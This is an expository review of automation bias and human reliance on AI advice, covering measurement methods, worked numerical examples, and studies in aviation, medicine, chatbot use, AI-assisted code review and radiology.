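# Automation Bias, Human Review and Organisational Culture in AI Risk

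## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. It matters wherever an organisation lets software advise or decide and relies on a person to catch its mistakes. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade press, describes a typical case. A hospital patient was due 300 mg of Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, but the screen of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet showed diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse who fetched the medicine noticed that the screen did not match the patient's medication record but assumed the screen was correct, so the patient received the wrong drug. Staff discovered the error only the next morning, when the patient had markedly low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

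The record was right, and the nurse had read it. The failure lay in the weighing of two sources, one of them a machine.

### The vocabulary

The nurse was a reviewer, a person who sees a system's output and can accept or change it. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from that output. A process has a human in the loop if a person must approve an automated decision or can stop it. The term describes the person's position in the process and doesn't imply that they check anything well.

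A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as in the dispensing mistake. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites another example, in which a computer wrongly read electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

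An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article, describes a study of doctors who sorted mammograms with computer help. When the computer failed to detect an abnormality, a significant number of them also took no action, and with ambiguous images they took the lack of a prompt as reassurance that the patient needed no further examination. Omission errors leave less evidence because the file contains no wrong advice.

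Automation complacency occurs when a reviewer monitors a system less because they assume it is working. PSQH treats it as overlapping with automation bias, and a single incident can involve both. The distinction still has some use, because a complacent reviewer does not look, while the nurse at the dispensing cabinet looked and then gave the screen precedence.

Two further terms describe a reviewer's behaviour regardless of its cause. Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. Under-reliance has its own causes, such as algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a human.

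Most of these ideas come from aviation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in 1983, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces automation bias as a named concept to research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s and describes how medicine took it up later. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept in 1996. PSQH cites their work as suggesting that people hand over to the machine both the task and the responsibility for it, and then watch less closely than they would if they were working alone. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition in which users accept computer output "as a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a shortcut in place of looking. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use of automation from its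 misuse (relying on it too much) and its disuse (neglecting it when it would help). Over-reliance has had most of the attention.

### Comparing judgements before and after the advice

When a doctor and a diagnostic program both give the wrong answer, the program may have misled the doctor, or the doctor may have been about to make the same mistake unaided. Experimenters cannot tell which from the final answer alone, so most use a procedure taken from research on human advice, in which the participant judges the case alone, sees the advice, and then judges again.

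The reviewer's first judgement and the system's advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) bases its measure on these cases. The table covers questions with two possible answers, so a reviewer and a system that are both wrong must have given the same answer.

| First judgement | System's advice | If the reviewer keeps the first judgement | If the reviewer changes it |
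|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right answer; reliance unknown | Wrong answer against both |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance (a negative consultation) |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the system (a positive consultation) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong answer; reliance unknown | Right answer against both |

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, proposed measuring the bias by counting negative consultations, in which a reviewer changes a right judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. This count is useful because it isolates harm that would probably not have occurred without the system. However, it measures commission errors, and includes omission errors only if the experimenter treats the system's silence as advice that nothing is wrong.

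Schemmer and colleagues turn the two middle rows of the table into two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of wrong first judgements that the reviewer corrects after right advice, divided by all cases in which a wrong first judgement met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of right first judgements that the reviewer keeps despite wrong advice, divided by all cases in which a right first judgement met wrong advice.

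Each rate runs from 0 to 1, and either is easy to maximise alone. A reviewer who accepts all of the system's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who ignores it all scores the reverse. Both rates are therefore needed to assess whether a reviewer can tell good advice from bad.

In their own experiment, each participant classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, with advice that the experimenters had selected to be wrong half the time. In the group of 100 that saw the advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9% and relative AI reliance was 29.6%. These people mostly stuck to their first answers, and their larger failure was under-reliance. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after.

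Asking for a first judgement can itself reduce over-reliance, a weakness of the procedure that Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People who have already committed to an answer have thought about the case and may be attached to their answer, which may partly explain the low figure of 29.6%. Many real reviewers see the system's output before they have formed any view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked for a first judgement and 20 relied on lay participants. The measured rates are useful for comparing conditions in an experiment, but they are only loose estimates of what happens in a hospital or a benefits office.

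### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer decides 100 cases with a system's help. The system is wrong in 20 cases, and the reviewer's first judgement is right in 15 of them. In 6 of those 15, the reviewer switches to the system's wrong answer. In the 80 cases where the system is right, the reviewer is wrong at first in 24 and corrects 18 of them after seeing the system's advice. The reviewer never changes a first judgement that agrees with the system.

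| First judgement | System's advice | Cases | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 71 | 83 |

Accuracy rises from 71 to 83, because the 18 corrections outnumber the 6 negative consultations. The system working alone would have scored 80. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 6 of the 15 cases where it could have done so (40%), so relative self-reliance is 60%. Relative AI reliance is 75%. Automation bias can occur even when the advice improves overall accuracy, and an organisation that looks only at overall accuracy will miss it.

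The measured rate depends heavily on the denominator. Six negative consultations are 6% of all cases and 40% of the cases in which this error was possible. A third method measures how often the final answer was wrong among all cases in which the system was wrong. That gives 11 out of 20, or 55%, because it includes the 5 cases that the reviewer would have got wrong anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies used this older method, 10 used the two rates, and 2 classified outcomes by whether the system's influence was beneficial or harmful. An over-reliance percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

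Published medical rates of automation bias usually use all cases as the denominator. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic aid in which clinicians gave up correct decisions for wrong advice in 6% of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a range of 6–11% in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed, and adds a new measurement. In its experiment, 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a computer's estimate beside the image. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the computer's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right ("positive consultations")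 and 38 were from right to wrong ("negative consultations"), so the rate of negative consultations was about 7% of all assisted estimates. The rate must be higher among cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong, because there are fewer of them.

The average error of the estimates fell over the same period, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit. So the computer's help improved the typical estimate, but the changes of verdict did more harm than good. Some of those 38 changes may not have been caused by the computer, because pathologists vary a lot on this task and a second estimate made two weeks later could cross the threshold by chance. Even so, the final estimates in the negative consultations were far from the truth, by about 24 points on average.

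*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* also reports that participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points where it was incorrect. Students had a similar gain of 13.0 points but a larger loss of 9.6 points. Goddard and colleagues had found the same general pattern in earlier clinical software. Most studies showed better performance overall, but they often failed to recognise the new errors that the software introduced.

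How far the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the system is wrong. If the reviewer in the example always behaved the same way, the advice would do more harm than good once the system was wrong in more than about 43% of cases. If it was wrong in fewer than about 14%, the reviewer would do worse than the system alone, because needless overrides would introduce more errors than the reviewer caught. The assumption of constant behaviour is generous, since early experiments on monitoring found that people's vigilance depends on how reliable the machine seems.

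### Why agreement and trust are poor evidence

A log in which reviewers accept 95% of a system's outputs does not establish whether they are rubber-stamping, since two competent judges of the same case will often agree because both are right. In the worked example, reviewer and system already agreed in 61 cases before the reviewer saw any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) both decline to infer reliance from such cases. *Knowing About Knowing* also gives formulas for two common statistics: the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the system, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer.

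Neither statistic shows whether the reliance was appropriate. The reviewer in the example switches in 24 of 39 disagreements and ends up agreeing with the system in 85 cases. Suppose a second reviewer makes the same first judgements and also switches 24 times, but follows all 15 pieces of wrong advice and accepts only 9 of the 24 useful corrections. Both reviewers have an agreement fraction of 85% and the same switch fraction, but the second finishes with 65 right answers instead of 83.

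When wrong advice confirms a reviewer's wrong first judgement, it may stop the reviewer from reconsidering. The two rates miss this effect because they exclude cases of initial agreement. The older approach counts these cases, but it also attributes to the system mistakes that the reviewer would have made without it.

A more basic problem with calling any acceptance of wrong advice a failure is that the reviewer does not know at the time that the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. If all 20 errors in the example were random and undetectable, the sensible policy would be to accept everything and score 80, compared with 71 unaided. All 15 exposed judgements would then become negative consultations, but it would be odd to call the reviewer biased. *A Decision Theoretic Framework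 for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance, and separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. It seems fair to call a reviewer biased mainly when they neglected available evidence against the advice, as with the medication record.

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring their behaviour, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined collected ratings of trust, confidence or some other impression alongside the behavioural measures. However, trust is an attitude and does not always match reliance, which is an action. A person may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*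 (2026), participants' reports of how much they relied on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

Trust ratings would not measure appropriate reliance even if they correlated perfectly with how often people follow advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked for trust ratings after the hotel reviews and found that people with higher trust accepted right advice that corrected them slightly more often and resisted wrong advice slightly less often. A high rating therefore suggests that a person accepts more advice, whether right or wrong, and could come from either the reviewer who finished with 83 right answers or the one who finished with 65.

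## Why people check less when a system is usually right

Reviewers who check a reliable system rarely find anything wrong, so they tend to check less. This is partly because their attention drifts towards work that seems to need it more, and partly because checking takes time and usually achieves nothing.

### Attention moves to other work

The standard psychological account comes from *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), which reviews experiments on complacency and automation bias, two problems that researchers had typically studied separately. In this account, an operator has several jobs and limited attention. When one job is automated and goes well for a while, the operator checks it less and spends the time on the manual jobs, where attention makes a visible difference. Checking less does no harm while the automation works, so nothing prompts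 the operator to resume checking. When the automation fails, the operator is busy with other jobs and misses the failure or notices it late.

This describes automation complacency, which leads most directly to omission errors. The description also covers commission errors, such as the nurse's at the dispensing cabinet, if attention includes thinking as well as looking.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every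 ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one.

Participants who only had to monitor caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is good evidence for the attention account, because complacency disappeared when no other task competed for attention. The comparison between constant and variable routines is harder to interpret. The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so people may also check less when a system is consistently poor, and keep checking when its reliability varies.

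Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both types of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task using gauges that were always accurate. Half also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses, and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases. The omission result is the more informative of the two because it has a comparison group.

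### When a check is worth its cost

The attention account treats reduced checking as something that happens to people. It can also be a sensible choice. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check detects an error if there is one, L is the loss that detection avoids, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check detects 80% of errors, an undetected error costs $500, and a check takes $10 of a reviewer's time. If the system is wrong in 1 case in 20, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 on average, twice its cost. If the system is wrong in 1 case in 200, the same check is worth $2, which is $8 less than it costs. A check breaks even when the system is wrong in 1 case in 40.

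The next table follows a reviewer who checks every case when checking pays and none when it does not.

| System's error rate | Value of one check | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors that get through | Loss from those errors | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $20 | 50 | 10 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 50 | $8 | 20 | 20 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $2 | 5 | 5 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |

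In the middle row, the system has improved a lot and the reviewer has responded sensibly, yet twice as many errors now get through. The total cost has still fallen, because the saving in review time exceeds the extra losses. Someone could conclude from the errors alone that the better system had made things worse, or from the total cost alone that nothing was wrong.

The argument for checking less depends on using the right value of p. An average error rate of 1 in 200 can hide a type of case in which the system often fails. Suppose 4% of the workload is unusual cases, and the system gets 1 in 10 of them wrong. These cases produce four-fifths of all the errors, and a check on one of them is worth $40. A reviewer who can recognise them should check them all and can reasonably skip most of the rest, but a reviewer who has stopped looking altogether can't tell which cases they are.

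The loss from an undetected error also varies. At an error rate of 1 in 200, a $10 check pays for itself if the error would cost more than $2,500, so the same reviewer might sensibly ignore a small invoice and read every line of a large one.

A reviewer who stops checking also stops learning what p is. Systems change, and so do the cases people give them, so p can change too. Fifty random checks would cost $500, and if the error rate had climbed from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, they would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one error. Each check would look like a waste at the old error rate, but together they would help the reviewer judge whether that rate still applies. This seems to me the strongest reason not to let checking fall to zero.

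Reviewers respond to their own costs rather than the total in the formula. When a loan or benefit is wrongly refused and the reviewer misses it, the applicant bears the loss. Suppose an undetected error costs the reviewer a tenth of what it costs overall, through reprimands and rework. With the system that is wrong in 1 case in 20, a check is then worth $2 to the reviewer and $20 to everyone together. If the reviewer needs that $10 of time for other work, it is rational for them to skip the check, even though this is wasteful overall. An organisation can have the same conflict with the people it serves. If it moves from the first row of the table to the second, it saves $10,000 in review costs, while the people who suffer from its errors lose an extra $5,000. This lowers the total cost but is not necessarily fair to those people.

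The economic and psychological explanations overlap, because c includes whatever else the reviewer could have done with that attention. When the reviewer has no other task, c is close to zero and almost any check is worthwhile, which fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found when monitoring was the only job. The formula fits their other result less well. It implies that people should check an unreliable routine often even if its reliability never changes, but participants seem to have responded to changes in reliability as well as to its level.

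### The effort of disagreeing

Besides looking at the output, a reviewer who disagrees with a system often has to fill in a form, give a reason or supply the right answer, while one who agrees just clicks. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this difference matters. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, though the researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and a random half also had to type in the right value for any they marked as incorrect.

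The people who had to type flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), presents this as a main result, but the same people also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference. So the extra effort made people more reluctant to disagree without making them less accurate overall. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

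The experiment also tested whether early correct answers make people complacent. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but performance on the remaining seven did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. This may be evidence against the idea that a few correct answers are enough to create complacency. However, the whole task lasted only about nine minutes (an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others), whereas complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the flight simulation.

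Participants' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about their views. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures, and the sceptics were more accurate overall despite raising more false alarms. This is only an association, and the task suited sceptics, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If a system were wrong in only 1 case in 200, reviewers who readily object would catch few errors and raise many false alarms.

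The value of a check also depends on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. If d in the checking formula is 0.31 instead of 0.8, a check at an error rate of 1 in 20 is worth $7.75 and no longer covers its $10 cost. A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to find the errors that matter may therefore be right that checking is pointless, and more checking by the same person would not help much.

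A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, so extra motivation did not obviously make up for the missing knowledge.

### Letting the system do the thinking

In Beck's task, participants could check the AI's figure against a table. People who ask a chatbot a question often have nothing to check its answer against unless they work out the problem themselves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on this situation and calls the result "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning.

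Their participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. About half its answers were wrong, so the study tested whether people deferred to planted errors from a system that was not usually right.

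The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 121 of whom had no access to the chatbot. The others consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer in 92.7% of trials where it was right and 79.8% of trials where it was wrong. Participants without access answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

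The 79.8% figure covers only trials in which people chose to consult the chatbot, and it includes people who would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway, since more than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with a faulty chatbot is a better measure of the harm, though it understates the effect of consulting the chatbot because it includes trials in which people did not consult it. If people on those trials did as well as the group without AI, accuracy after consulting a faulty answer was about 19%, or 27 points below the unaided rate. This estimate is rough because people chose when to consult the chatbot.

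Even in this experiment, access to the chatbot did not reduce overall accuracy. Accuracy with the chatbot was about 51%, roughly five points above the unaided group, when trials with right and wrong chatbot answers are weighted equally. The chatbot was wrong half the time but still helped on balance, because the questions were hard enough that most people got fewer than half right on their own. More worryingly, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

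In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Shaw and Nave expected this to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people consulted it about as often with the timer as without it (49.9% and 53.9% of trials) and followed its wrong answers at similar rates (72.3% and 74.6%). Time pressure mainly made people less accurate. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong was 12.1% with the timer and 20.4% without it. When the chatbot was right, they scored 71.3% and 80.0%, far above what either group managed unaided.

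In the third experiment, 450 participants either answered as before or received immediate feedback on each answer, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right one. Payment and feedback together raised the rate at which people rejected the AI's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, but the design cannot separate their effects. Paid participants still scored only 45.5% when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without AI. They therefore could have answered many of the questions they got wrong.

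Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to consult it and follow its errors, consistent with Beck and colleagues' findings on attitudes.

### Whether "cognitive surrender" is a new phenomenon

Shaw and Nave distinguish surrender, a broad disposition in which people stop deliberating, from automation bias, which concerns particular errors of omission and commission. They also distinguish surrender from offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for one step and keeps control of the rest. By their definition, a person can surrender to a right answer as well as a wrong one, and this can be sensible if the system is better than the person.

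Someone who asks a chatbot before forming any view never produces evidence of their own, unlike the nurse, who had evidence and discounted it. The usual procedure for measuring over-reliance would miss the chatbot user because it begins with an unaided judgement.

However, the experiments recorded a familiar commission error, in which people acted on wrong advice. Automation bias, defined as a shortcut used in place of looking, already covers not thinking. The follow rates also do not show that people stopped thinking, because a participant who considered the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would have given the same answer as one who copied it without reading. People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones (20.2% and 7.3% in the first experiment), so at least some of them were scrutinising what they read.

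The third experiment was partly a response to this problem. If people deferred because they believed the chatbot was accurate, feedback should have weakened their deference, and it did. The deference that remained is not strong evidence for a separate phenomenon, because each participant saw only six questions with AI available and had little chance to learn how often it failed. "Cognitive surrender" is a useful name for one way people make commission errors, in which they never form their own judgement. To show that it is more than that, experimenters would need to measure participants' thinking directly instead of inferring it from their answers.

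### More output than anyone can check

A reviewer who wants to check carefully may still lack the time. Someone with 500 items to approve in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each if they take no breaks. The participants in Beck's experiment spent about that long on a single table and still missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check 96 of the 500 items. Each check then takes time away from checking other items, so c rises with the workload even if the system's reliability stays the same.

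Software companies provide the best current evidence, because programmers record their reviews. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 their output had roughly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

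The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. It seems that each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved the extra work with less scrutiny.

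Misplaced trust in AI does not seem to be the main explanation. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Reviewers apparently gave AI-written changes at least as much scrutiny as other changes, but had too many changes of every kind to review.

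The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, a common sign that something had gone wrong, fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviews may have caught what people missed, or reviewers may have skipped the changes that least needed review, as they should under the checking formula. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault, which becomes less likely if fewer people read the code.

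Other projects show a similar fall in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. The human review rate held steady at about 80% for pull requests without traceable AI use and was typically lower for those with it, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. The fall in both groups again suggests that reviewers' workload matters as well as their view of AI.

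The problem is sharper with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may ask its user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and a user who has approved dozens of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one. Here too, approval rates alone don't show how often people read the requests. Pull requests from agents provide somewhat better evidence. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular code projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. The paper warns that maintainers may inspect a change without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, contributors with little ownership of the code got approval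 faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with people checking less overall, because the analysis includes only changes that someone chose to discuss. People may examine an agent's work closely when they examine it at all, and still leave a growing share of it unread.

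## How people weigh a machine's advice against their own judgement

A reviewer who reads the advice still has to decide how much it should change their mind. Probability theory sets a standard for this, and several recent experiments have measured how far people depart from it.

### Combining two pieces of evidence

The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. An ideal reviewer starts from the prior odds, which reflect how common the condition is, and multiplies:

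final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of own evidence × likelihood ratio of the advice

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have an infection, so the prior odds are 0.25. A doctor finds a sign that is three times as likely in infected patients as in uninfected ones, and an AI gives a positive result that is six times as likely.

| What the doctor does with the AI's result | Calculation | Final odds | Probability of infection |
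|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.25 × 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Gives it full weight, as independent evidence | 0.25 × 3 × 6 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Allows for overlap, so that it adds a factor of 3 | 0.25 × 3 × 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Gives it half weight, as independent evidence | 0.25 × 3 × 6^0.5 | 1.84 | 65% |

The answer of 82% is right only if the two findings are independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient is infected, the doctor's finding doesn't help us predict the AI's result. This condition often fails, for instance when the doctor and the AI examine the same scan. If their evidence overlaps so much that the AI's result only triples the doctor's existing odds that the patient is infected, the right answer is 69%, and a doctor who still answers 82% has counted the shared evidence twice.

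The opposite mistake is underweighting the AI's result. If the result really is independent, a doctor who gives it half weight (by raising its likelihood ratio to the power of 0.5) ends up with a probability of 65% instead of 82%.

These errors can also offset each other, so someone can get close to the right answer while misjudging both how good the advice is and how much of it is new. For example, a doctor who overlooks the overlap and gives the AI half weight reaches 65%, four points below the right answer of 69%.

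### Radiologists and a more accurate AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports the most thorough test of this model on professionals. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. An AI called CheXpert estimated from the X-ray alone how likely various abnormalities were. Radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

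Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once, so the experimenters could compare the four conditions without memories of earlier readings affecting the results. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. These repeated readings showed how a radiologist's opinion of a patient changed with the AI's help.

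To measure accuracy, the experimenters asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every case and counted an abnormality as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. This standard is an expert consensus and could be wrong, but many chest conditions have no definitive test. The main results held up under several other ways of constructing the standard.

By this measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a typical radiologist's judgement with the AI's output would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Yet access to the AI did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%, so they could benefit from additional information.

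The radiologists took the AI's estimates into account, as the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when they could see them. The AI had no average effect on accuracy because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain. The AI also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure and less accurate when they had been confident that nothing was there.

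Underweighting cannot explain the harm by itself, because a person who adjusts their judgement too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer than if they had not adjusted it. Something else must have moved the radiologists too far or in the wrong direction, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that it was double counting.

People who misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with a machine's can even adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 20% of X-rays, and a radiologist who has spotted strong signs of it puts the chance at 70%. The AI's estimate is 40%. Since 40% is above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence should raise their estimate from 70% to 86%. But the AI examined the same image. If the signs are that strong, 40% may be lower than the AI would be expected to give when the abnormality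 is present, and the radiologist should then lower their estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that double counting would move radiologists in the wrong direction in about 23% of assessments. In those cases, the AI increased their average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25%, they would still move in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52%, they would move in the right direction but possibly too far, and their error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these effects nearly cancel, which explains the disappointing average.

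To estimate the size of the underweighting, they fitted a model of this form:

log of final odds = *d* × log of odds without the AI + *b* × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

An ideal reviewer has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and allows for any overlap when calculating the AI's likelihood ratio. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists ignored the overlap and gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI 0.26. With those weights, the doctor in the infection example would move from 43% to only 55%, which is too low whether the right answer is 69% or 82%.

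These weights are typical of the group, but 48% of the radiologists did improve on average with the AI. The experiment's registered plan did not include the estimation procedure, so I trust the observed pattern of help and harm more than the exact value of 0.26. The radiologists also had only written instructions, a video and 50 example cases to learn how the AI behaved, although about 60% had used other AI tools before. More experience might produce better weights. Simple distrust does not seem to explain the weights, since only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

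If people combine evidence this badly, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases an organisation should give to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist with the AI. Assuming that a radiologist costs $10 a case, the AI should decide nearly all cases if a missed abnormality costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, has since complained that "We're stuck between distrust and dependence", and in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he and the physician Eric Topol argued for a clear separation of roles between radiologists and AI.

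### Overconfidence in one's own evidence

Underweighting advice and overrating one's own evidence can produce similar estimates. Suppose the doctor's examination had pointed against infection, with a likelihood ratio of one third, while the AI's independent result still had a ratio of 6. The correct probability of infection would then be 33%. A doctor who gives the AI's result half weight reaches 17%, while one who gives it full weight but treats their own evidence as twice as strong on the log scale (one ninth instead of one third) reaches 14%.

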